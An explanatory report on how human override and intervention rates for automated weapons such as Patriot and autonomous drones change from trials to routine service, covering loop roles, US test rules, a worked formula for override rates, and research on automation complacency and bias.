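# How human override and intervention rates change as military autonomy moves from trials to fielding

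## How people supervise automated weapons, from first tests to routine use

In an automated weapon, a computer does part of the work of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to fire and guiding the shot. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly against aircraft and missiles, which can arrive before a crew could complete those steps by hand. Examples in an April 2026 paper by ARI, a US advocacy group, include the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system. Under set conditions, each can select and fire at a target without a person triggering that shot. Militaries are now adding drones, ground vehicles and boats that steer themselves or help to choose targets.

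Nearly all of these machines have an operator, someone at a console or handheld controller who watches the machine and can change what it does. An *intervention* is any operator action that changes what an automated system is doing, including taking control, correcting it or stopping it. An *override* is an intervention that reverses or blocks a specific machine decision. For example, a driver who takes the wheel of a robot truck at a planned handover point is intervening, but if the driver takes it because the truck has chosen a path into a ditch, the intervention is also an override.

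How often operators override an automated weapon or intervene in its operation depends partly on how often the weapon is wrong, what it lets them do, what their orders are, and who they are. All of these can change between a first trial and routine use, sometimes without anyone altering the weapon.

### One engagement, step by step

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) breaks a Patriot engagement into four steps and marks where a person can act in each. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has been involved with Patriot for more than 35 years.

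First the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds information the radar cannot supply, such as a neighbouring unit's report or a friendly aircraft's flight plan. IFF (identification friend or foe) also helps at this stage by sending a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with an identifying reply. A crew that doubts the classification can question it now, well before anyone discusses firing.

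The next step is to decide whether the object is hostile and whether it is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile, the aircraft is safe in semi-automatic mode unless someone mistakenly approves the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, so a crew that is distracted, unsure or slow will let it shoot the aircraft down. If the missile is real, semi-automatic mode is riskier because a slow crew will let the missile through. Which mode is safer depends on which error is more likely and which does more harm.

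Whether operators can intervene also depends on how much time they have. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too brief for a person to take part in each step, which is why crews use automatic mode for them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that in missile defence the window may be too short for an operator to respond effectively, and that the operator may blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it at all. A console can therefore have a working stop control that nobody could realistically use in time. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, but its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, where the windows are likely to be shortest.

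### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who work on these systems describe the operator's role by its place in a decision "loop". An operator *in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it, while an operator *on the loop* can stop a system that otherwise acts without approval. The Department of Defense guidebook adds a third term, *out of the loop*, for a system that operates without human oversight or intervention.

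US policy on autonomy in weapons uses different terms: the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, refers to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the two sets of terms.

| Operator's role | If the operator does nothing | What an override looks like | Nearest Pentagon category |
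|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No shot | Rejecting a target the machine proposes | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The system fires | Halting an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The system fires | None available | Autonomous, without supervision |

The middle columns matter for counting overrides. An in-the-loop system needs an operator's decision each time, so its log can record both approvals and rejections. An on-the-loop system doesn't need approval, so its log can show only when somebody pressed stop. When nobody did, the operator may have checked the target and agreed, or may have been looking at another screen.

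People can control an automated weapon partly by setting limits before it is used. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control through human–machine interaction during use from limits set beforehand, either on the weapon itself (the types of target it may attack) or on where and when it operates. The interface, meaning the screens, buttons and software through which an operator watches and commands the weapon, is the fallback if those limits fail or circumstances on the ground change. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea has probably removed many of the errors that an operator would otherwise have had to catch. Operators would then override the weapon less often because they had fewer errors to correct, even if the software and their own diligence were unchanged.

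### The same machine in different roles

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a single autonomous system may work in any or all of the three roles at different times. The guidebook therefore calls for testing the system with and without human involvement, in cases where the design relies on an intervention that never comes, and during transitions between roles.

Crews can switch Patriot in and out of automatic mode. When the system was first issued in 1984, the Army's official guidance was not to use automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews can also set the launchers to standby or ready. Hawley recounts that in 2003, commanders who wanted another look before any shot had their units leave the system in automatic but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This in effect put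 a person back in the loop, but awkwardly, because the order to make a launcher ready was now also the order to fire at whatever the computer had already selected.

Operating procedure, as well as hardware, can keep a human in control of a weapon. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and says the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself while the operator supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview the firm's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must still make the final decision. Just Security concludes that design choices and operating procedure together make the weapon semi-autonomous when it could be autonomous. If a military relaxed that procedure, the operator's role would change even though the drone stayed the same. This account of the Altius relies on the company's description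 of its own product, so it shows the operator's intended role but little about what crews do under pressure.

Air defence commanders already feel pressure to move in that direction. In Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025), Lieutenant General Gainey, a US Army air defence officer, says of how far future systems will go: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to."

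An operator's official role can also differ from the real one. US air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and users have been willing to say they meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station, and a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice, whatever its mode. ARI goes further, arguing that on-the-loop supervision in general becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Hawley's judgement rests on long observation of one weapon. ARI is making a case for legislation, and its claim is broader than any published count of operator behaviour could support. The mode written in a manual describes what the operator is allowed to do, and both accounts give reason to look elsewhere for evidence of how the operator behaves.

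### Who sits at the console

A new weapon traditionally passes through a fixed series of stages: early research, tests by the manufacturer, developmental testing, operational testing, and fielding, with some follow-on testing afterwards. A different person supervises it at almost every stage.

*Developmental testing* checks whether the machine works as its designers intended. Engineers and professional testers mostly operate it, first from the company and later from the government. If the machine moves, a safety pilot or safety driver often rides in it or holds a remote control, ready to take over before it hits something. These people know the software's weak points and watch closely for short periods. They lose little by stopping a run early, and the test range's safety rules may require it. Frequent interventions are therefore normal at this stage, and some reflect the range's caution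 more than the machine's quality.

Title 10 of the US Code defines *operational testing* as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". For a major programme, it also bars the contractor's employees from being involved in conducting the test, with some exceptions. The separation dates from 1971, when, according to the National Academies, the Pentagon told the services to assign operational tests to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. The US Army also runs *limited user tests*, smaller operational tests in which soldiers try the system to answer a restricted set of questions, usually before the full test.

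The crews in these tests are soldiers, sailors or airmen rather than engineers, so their behaviour is far better evidence of what will happen in service. But they are a selected group. They have usually just finished training on the new equipment, they know that evaluators are watching, and they face more engagements in days than a deployed crew might see in months. The law can require tests to include typical users, but it is much harder to reproduce the boredom of routine service.

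The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the current rules for operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. The second evaluation comes close to measuring whether operators override when they should, but a test without surprises could easily miss failures to do so. Hawley reports that in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, incidents like those behind the 2003 cases of *fratricide* (firing on one's own or allied forces by mistake) still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

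*Fielding* means issuing a system to ordinary units for operational use. From then on, its operators are whoever is assigned to those units. According to Hawley, routine Army postings move Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient. The crew that intervened promptly in the trial may have left the unit within a few years, and its successors will have learned the system from a shorter course and many uneventful shifts.

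Real programmes are less orderly than this sequence suggests. Under the Department of Defense directive, a prototype counts as fielded once a unit uses it operationally, even if it never went through a conventional acquisition programme. Under the Pentagon's guidebook, testing should run continuously from early development until after fielding, because software keeps changing. This is sensible engineering, but it undermines a simple before-and-after comparison, because the crew, the operating procedure and the code may all have changed between a trial and the third year of service. Hawley complains that under the older, strictly sequential method, most serious evaluation came just before milestone reviews, when it was too late to redesign much, so weapons were fielded with known problems in how crews and machines worked together.

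### What evidence is public

Four kinds of public evidence bear on how operators behave, and each has a characteristic gap.

Official test reports are the closest thing to systematic measurement. In 1971, Congress began requiring the Pentagon to send it operational test results. But the public versions tend to give overall verdicts on a weapon without detailed performance figures, and they cover the selected crews described above.

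Accident inquiries cover weapons in actual service and can reconstruct an engagement second by second. But they start from failures, so they don't count the times an operator stopped a bad shot or rightly allowed a good one. They are also open to hindsight bias. Hawley accuses the Army board that examined one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of this bias, for judging that the officer in charge had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch.

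Laboratory studies can measure what share of a system's errors people catch, because the experimenter plants the errors in a simulation and knows which decisions are wrong. But the participants are often students or other volunteers, nobody's life depends on the result, and sessions last hours rather than the months of a deployment.

Journalism and company statements are often the only sources on recent weapons, as with the Altius. They are good evidence of the operator's intended role but weak evidence of how often operators exercise it.

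Published override rates from service are scarce, and no public record tracks one weapon's override rate from trials into routine use. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because a successful override leaves no wreckage and leads to no board of inquiry. Patriot crews operating in automatic mode during the 1991 war reportedly had several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Hawley can cite these only as anecdotes, despite his extensive access to the system.

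## Measuring an override rate and comparing trials with service

An *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of machine decisions that the operator had a real chance to override. It depends on three other rates:

- the machine's error rate, *e*: the share of its decisions that are wrong
- the *catch rate*, *h*: the share of those errors that the operator overrides
- the *false override rate*, *f*: the share of the machine's correct decisions that the operator overrides anyway, for example by halting a shot at a real missile

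Operators override wrong decisions in a fraction *eh* of all cases and correct ones in a fraction (1 − *e*)*f*. The override rate *r* is the sum:

*r* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

A hypothetical weapon gets 10% of its decisions wrong in trials. Its operators override 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and the operators override 80 of these and miss 20. They also override 45 of the 900 correct decisions, for a total of 125 overrides, a rate of 12.5%.

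In service, the override rate falls to 6.5%. This could be because the software has improved and now errs only 2% of the time, or because the software is no better and operators now catch 20% of its errors instead of 80%.

| | Trials | Service, better machine | Service, less watchful operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error rate (*e*) | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Catch rate (*h*) | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
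| **Override rate (*r*)** | **12.5%** | **6.5%** | **6.5%** |
| Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct decisions overridden per 1,000 | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| **Errors uncaught per 1,000** | **20** | **4** | **80** |

A commander who sees only the fall from 12.5% to 6.5% can't tell which of these happened, although twenty times as many errors get through when the cause is a less watchful operator. A combination of the two changes could also produce the same fall. If the machine's error rate halved to 5% and the operator's catch rate dropped to 35%, the override rate would again be 6.5%, but about 33 errors per 1,000 decisions would get through, which is more than in the trials.

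A low catch rate also makes the override rate a poor indicator that the software is getting worse. If the software's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the override rate rises from 12.5% to 20% when operators catch 80% of errors, but only from 6.5% to 8% when they catch 20%.

### Telling a better machine from a less watchful operator

Reviewing the overrides to count how many were justified is of limited help in telling a better machine from a less watchful operator. With the better machine, 16 of every 65 overrides are justified, compared with 20 of every 65 with the less watchful operator. A reviewer would need several hundred overrides to distinguish those two proportions with any confidence.

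The decisions that operators let stand are far more informative. In both service cases operators let 935 of every 1,000 decisions stand, but these include 4 errors in one case and 80 in the other. A reviewer who checked a random 200 of them should find about one error if the machine has improved and about 17 if the operator has stopped catching errors.

Measuring *h*, the share of a system's errors that operators catch, requires knowing what each target really was. Testers know this on a test range because they placed the targets. In combat the evidence may be gone, and a reviewer who works from the same images as the operator may repeat the operator's mistake. Evaluators can instead plant known errors and count how many the operators catch, which measures *h* directly.

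In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former US Marine Corps test pilot, proposes a partial version of this kind of review for test pilots. Each occasion on which a pilot steps in to correct an AI system would be rated from 1 to 6. The rating depends on what the pilot avoided, from inconvenience to major damage or deaths, and on whether an existing procedure covered the situation or the pilot had to improvise. These ratings would add information that an override rate lacks, because the rate gives equal weight to a nuisance stop and a prevented shootdown. Joslin also wants evaluators to check whether each intervention preserved or reduced safety margins, which would separate caught errors from false overrides.

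But the decision tree behind the scale first checks whether the pilot intervened and classes the case as normal if not, so errors that the pilot missed go unrated. The scale could give good estimates of *eh* and (1 − *e*)*f* without giving *e* or *h* separately.

It also helps to compare how *h* and *f* change. If both fall, the operators have probably become more reluctant to intervene. If *h* falls and *f* stays the same, they have become worse at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions, perhaps because they look at the evidence less. More training in reading the display might help with the second problem but do little for the first.

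Even the direction of a change in the override rate can mislead. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an imaginary air traffic control assistant whose advice the controller can't understand in time. Controllers may ignore the assistant or follow its advice without understanding it, so the same defect could raise the override rate in one control room and lower it in another. Among other remedies, Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in the recommendations that operators accept. This seems a sensible use of override rates, since a sudden change, or a sharp difference between one crew and the rest, is a reason to investigate even if the rate doesn't show what is wrong.

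### Choosing the denominator

The formula gives overrides per decision, which suits a weapon that makes separate decisions, such as classifying an aircraft or selecting a target. A self-driving vehicle adjusts its path many times a second, so counting each adjustment as a decision is not useful. Vehicle testers may prefer to count interventions per hour, per kilometre or per mission.

| Denominator | Suits | What can change the rate when machine and operator stay the same |
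|---|---|---|
| Decision | Target classification and engagement | The mix of easy and hard decisions |
| Hour | Staffing and workload | How many decisions arrive each hour |
| Kilometre | Ground vehicles and boats | Terrain, traffic, sea state and speed |
| Mission | Planning how many machines one operator can supervise | The length and difficulty of missions |

Hourly override rates are most misleading for air defence. Suppose a crew faces 40 decisions an hour in a test and two an hour on a quiet deployment. If it overrides 12.5% of decisions in both settings, it makes five overrides an hour in the test and one every four hours on deployment. Its hourly rate falls by 95%, even though neither the crew nor the weapon has changed.

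Distance has a similar problem, because a kilometre of surfaced road may be easier for a robot truck than a hundred metres of broken ground. One remedy is to report the rate separately for each type of terrain. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) models a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scans the road ahead and either a person or an AI judges whether the road is clear. In the model, the AI is faster than the person, but its performance varies much more between terrains, so an average over all terrains would mostly reflect where the vehicle drove.

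Whatever the denominator, planned handovers need a separate count, because they add to the rate without correcting anything.

### Decisions that leave no time to intervene

An override rate should count only the decisions that operators had a real chance to override. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 400 come too fast for anyone to react. Operators override 75 of the other 600, so the override rate is 12.5%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 7.5%. If the weapon later meets faster targets and 700 of 1,000 decisions leave no time to react, operators with the same habits will override about 38 of the remaining 300. The override rate is still 12.5%, but the figure based on all decisions has halved to about 3.8%. A reader might conclude from that drop that the machine had improved or that operators had stopped paying attention.

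The fast decisions still matter because nobody can catch the errors in them. If 10% of decisions are wrong, 400 fast ones contain 40 errors, all uncaught. The other 600 contain 60 errors, and operators who catch 80% of them miss 12. More than three quarters of the uncaught errors therefore come from decisions that the override rate rightly excludes. A test report should state how many decisions left no time to intervene and how many of those were wrong, alongside the override rate.

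One workable rule for choosing which decisions to count is to measure how long trained crews need to recognise and stop a planted error in trials, and then exclude decisions that allow less time than, say, nine crews in ten needed. The time allowed should run from when the relevant information appears on the operator's screen to the last moment when an abort would still work. An operator may also have had no real chance to intervene if the radio link had dropped, or if they were busy with another drone when the warning appeared. The second case is debatable, because a busy operator reflects a fault in staffing or design, and excluding every such decision would hide it. It seems better to count those decisions and record the operator's workload beside them.

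### Why trial rates tend to run high

Override rates differ between trials and service for reasons unrelated to whether the machine improves, and most of these raise the trial rate.

**Stopping rules.** When range staff stop runs early out of caution, some stops catch real errors and others interrupt a machine that was about to recover, so both *h* and *f* rise. Nobody can be sure which stops were needed, because each stop prevented the outcome that would have shown it. Testers can replay the recorded situation in a simulator to see what the machine would have done, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. The rules may also change. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to reflect that uncrewed machines pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. If ranges respond by allowing more risk, interventions will fall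 from one trial to the next even if the software stays the same.

Procedures can also change within a single programme. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a drone flown by a neural network. A safety analysis just before its flight tests led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The analysts found, among other things, that it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the machine. When the handover is unclear, it is hard to tell whether a human input was an override.

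A good test contains many more difficult situations per hour than ordinary service does, because testers want to find failures. The Department of Defense manual on operational tests requires test plans to give priority to conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. It also requires an independent set of test data that includes examples unlike those used in training.

The effect can be large enough to produce the whole fall in the worked example. Suppose the machine gets 1% of easy cases wrong and 19% of hard ones. If the trial is half easy and half hard, the overall error rate is 10%. If only one case in 20 is hard in service, the error rate is 1.9%. With *h* at 80% and *f* at 5%, the override rate drops from 12.5% to 6.4%. The machine now looks like the better one in the table, but only because its cases are easier, and an enemy who learns what confuses it can make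 them hard again. Testers can correct for this by calculating the rates for easy and hard cases separately and weighting them by how often each is likely to occur in service, but the weights depend on a forecast of what the enemy will do.

Engineers running a developmental test will usually catch more errors than newly posted soldiers. Operators who know that a test will contain faults will usually catch more too, because they look for them, but they may also see some that aren't there. Operational tests are meant to use ordinary crews, but Joslin expects flight testers to be aboard or at a remote station in both developmental and operational tests of AI-flown aircraft, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine.

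A trial shift of an hour or two is a poor guide to the eighth hour of a night watch, when habit and fatigue may have lowered the catch rate. Testers can report overrides by time on watch to show any decline within a shift, but few trials last long enough to reveal a decline over months.

Some distortions in trials push the rate down. With no live warhead and nobody downrange, a test team may let an error run to study it, which lowers *h*. On balance, though, the override rate is still likely to fall after fielding even if the machine and the quality of supervision stay the same, so a fall alone is weak evidence that either has changed.

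It makes more sense to compare override rates from similar situations in trials and service. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop held by a University of Maryland laboratory that does defence and intelligence research, recommends matching the context of a test to the context of use. It suggests doing so through field exercises and wargames, simulation, and software that records data in the background while operators work. Background recording is probably the most useful for override rates, because operators can't easily behave differently for a log that is always running. A test team could then find situations in the service log that resemble those in the trial, and compare the rates for those alone.

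### What a trial without failures shows

Weapons often reach a decision about fielding with a record of no serious failures in the trial. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If the true chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

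(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 engagements without a mistaken shot, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Even if the trial was sound, a force that went on to fight 1,000 similar engagements could expect as many as ten mistaken shots.

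For the catch rate, the relevant *n* is the number of errors the machine made, which may be very small. A machine with a 2% error rate will make about 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. If the operators catch all 20, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% on the share they would miss in the long run (the exact figure is 14%). To show at the same confidence that they miss no more than 5%, they would have to catch about 60 errors in a row, which would take about 3,000 decisions. The better the machine gets, the less testers can learn from a trial about the person supervising it. Testers can get around this by planting errors, provided they are as hard to spot as the real ones.

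The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. Three hundred engagements fought by two crews in one week aren't 300 independent attempts, because a crew that misunderstands a symbol will misread it every time. Similarly, 50 repeats of the same scenario don't provide 50 separate pieces of evidence about other scenarios. For an error that comes from how a crew was trained, the effective *n* may be closer to the number of crews. The limit also applies only to the conditions of the trial. If targets, weather or operators are different in service, the failure rate can exceed 3/*n* without contradicting the test.

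The Department of Defense guidebook suggests plotting incorrect decisions and losses of control over time and fitting a *reliability growth curve*, a statistical model of how failures decline as engineers fix their causes. Program managers can use the curve to estimate when a system will be good enough. The guidebook cautions that most such models do not account for changes in the environment, and moving from a test range to a deployed unit is such a change. If testers use overrides as a stand-in for incorrect decisions, a crew that gradually stopped checking would produce the same downward curve as a machine whose faults were disappearing.

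### What US guidance asks testers to record about operators

The Department of Defense operational test manual, in force since December 2024, covers much of what is needed to estimate these rates. Testers must evaluate how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and how well users can predict it and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also assess how easy it is to use, whether users have confidence in it, and whether their instructions are adequate. The manual calls for quantitative measurements of operators' mental and physical state, and each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating how people and machine work together.

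In the formula, the accuracy measure roughly corresponds to 1 − *e*, and the measure of users' reactions to unexpected behaviour to *h*. But the manual doesn't call for an override rate, and nothing in its list corresponds directly to *f*. It sets no minimum number of errors that operators must face and no threshold they must meet. A tester could comply by reporting that crews recognised unexpected behaviour in most cases, without saying how many cases there were or how often crews overrode the machine when it was right. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

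The Department of Defense guidebook, which covers the earlier developmental tests, advises testers of systems with a person in the loop to concentrate on whether the interface presents the machine's recommendations clearly enough for an informed decision. For systems with a person on the loop, it advises checking whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. However, a machine that confidently mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile may detect no anomaly and raise no alert. A test built around alerts would not show whether the operator would notice such an error unprompted.

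The guidebook recommends measuring accuracy, response time and how well the result matches the commander's intent, and adjusting for stress, workload and fatigue. It acknowledges that existing measures rely on one-off test cases that don't capture how people and machines perform together, and that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. Tools for setting human performance standards are still in development. Joslin, writing in Defense Acquisition Magazine, finds that current US rules and guidance often have no standard terms for testing AI systems on aircraft. Two programmes that both report "pilot interventions" may therefore be counting different things.

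## Why operators intervene less, or more, as they get used to automation

As operators get used to a machine, the share of its errors they catch may change, and so may the share of its correct decisions they override. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the early 1990s, at first with aircraft cockpits in mind. They distinguish two ways of relying on a machine too much. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually when other demands compete for the operator's attention. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice, or taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

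Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. This happens if Patriot misclassifies a friendly aircraft in automatic mode and the crew lets it fire because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In a *commission error*, the operator acts on wrong advice, such as by approving the same shot in semi-automatic mode.

### How steady performance dulls monitoring

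*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were catching substantially fewer of the software's misses than those in the other group. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

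*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Participants watched four gauges whose pointers normally wavered around the centre. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer off centre. Usually the software detected the malfunction, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

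The software detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its high setting and nine at its low setting. Among participants whose software stayed at one setting, half had the high setting and half had the low one. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The groups with constant and changing software reliability didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. The changing group was soon catching more than 80% of the software's misses, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 misses per block, so the software's average reliability can't explain the gap. Within the constant group, people with low-reliability software didn't do measurably better than those with high-reliability software, although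 they had far more evidence that it was unreliable. This comparison is weak, because an even split would put only six people on each side.

The experimenters draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment* to explain their results: people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar experience reinforces that view. Software that keeps changing unsettles that first impression.

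If the same thing happens with weapons, fielding could lower the catch rate by making the machine's behaviour more predictable. In developmental tests, engineers change the code between runs and testers look for conditions that break it. A deployed crew may see the same software release handle similar traffic in the same way for months between updates. No published experiment has tested this on a weapon, but later research on decision aids is consistent with it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

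Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it. They also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second person at the console may therefore be less of a safeguard than it seems, especially if both people start from the machine's answer.

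### Four causes of fewer overrides

**Better reliability** is the harmless cause: a machine that makes fewer errors leaves operators less to correct, however closely they watch it.

The constant-reliability groups showed complacency by **checking less**. In another part of their 1992 work, Parasuraman and colleagues fully automated one task at a time and introduced small irregularities, such as a slowly drifting target. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these in the steering task, 40% in the gauge task and only 25% in the fuel task. The experimenters had discouraged active searching, so these figures reflect casual supervision, which may be a fair model of a quiet watch.

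**Less time, or more systems per operator**, can lower the catch rate without any change in attitude. Suppose each drone makes one targeting decision a minute and a proper check takes 20 seconds. An operator can check every decision from three drones, half from six and a quarter from twelve. If a check reveals 80% of errors, the catch rate falls from 80% with three drones to 40% with six and 20% with twelve. A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that an operator is careless, because the operator could be checking decisions constantly.

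The 1993 results fit this account, since the failure to catch misses disappeared when people had only one task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, also provides some evidence on time pressure. Participants identified aircraft, received advice and could then change their answers. They changed them about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and more heavily obscured pictures, so the effect of time alone isn't known.

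**Deference** occurs when operators look at the evidence but give the machine's answer too much weight. How much the machine does for them appears to affect how much they defer. Researchers divide automation into stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* rises as a machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

In pooled results from 18 experiments, higher degrees of automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked, but worse performance when it failed and people had to take over. The rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.51 and −0.34. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when the degree of automation was higher (−0.29). Problems seemed most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In air defence, that would be the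 step from labelling an aircraft "probably hostile" to recommending that the crew fire at it.

Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures may also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from a decision made higher up, even if the log showed only an operator pressing "approve".

An interface may also restrict overrides. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI system helped people oversee a safety-critical task. Depending on the condition, participants could choose from all six actions or from only four, two or one, with the rest greyed out because the AI had classed them as unsafe. Participants with only one available action couldn't override the AI at all. The AI was always right, and the researchers wanted to know whether restrictions that improve safety weaken the moral responsibility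 that human oversight is supposed to preserve.

The four causes leave different traces, provided that the system records what operators look at as well as which buttons they press.

| Cause of fewer overrides | What happens to the catch rate | What else the records may show |
|---|---|---|
| Better reliability | Holds steady | Fewer errors among the decisions operators let stand |
| Less checking | Falls, even on quiet shifts | Operators open fewer images or tracks before accepting a decision |
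| Less time or more systems | Falls mainly when decisions pile up | Checks are short or missing at busy moments |
| Deference | Falls even when operators check | Operators open the right evidence and still accept the wrong answer |

The causes overlap. A commander who sees that machines have become more reliable may give each operator more of them to supervise, which leaves less time to check each one. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley warned that operators' behaviour is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and because individuals differ widely.

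### Cadets, the public and AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a large sample to study automation bias in a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, then received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

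Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who did well in practice also deferred less. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

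The survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they gained experience, so the curve doesn't show that an individual operator starts out wary, becomes overconfident in the machine, and then becomes better calibrated. Switching also isn't necessarily an error, because some of the advice was correct.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They describe the work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer from the picture.

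| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to overrides because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. By that estimate, cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations, while the public followed more than one in six. The percentages in the rows above are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

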